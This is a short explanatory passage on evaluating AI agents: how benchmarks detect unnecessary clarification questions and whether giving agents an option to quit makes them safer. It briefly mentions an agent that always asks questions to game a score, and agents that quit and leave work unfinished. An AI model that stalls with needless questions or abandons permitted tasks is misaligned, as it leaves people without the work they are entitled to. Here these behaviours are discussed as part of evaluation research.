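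A test of when agents ask for clarification also has to detect unnecessary questions, or an agent that always asked would get a perfect score. HiL-Bench measures how many of an agent's questions are relevant. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) instead removes information from half of its tasks, for instance by deleting "black" or "leather" from a shopping request. An agent should ask questions only in the incomplete tasks.

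An agent with nobody to ask may still be able to stop. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025) found that giving language-model agents an explicit option to quit made them substantially safer on the ToolEmu benchmark, with little loss of helpfulness. Quitting is cruder than asking, because it leaves the task unfinished even when one answer would have been enough to complete it. It may also be unsafe, for example for a surgical robot halfway through an operation.
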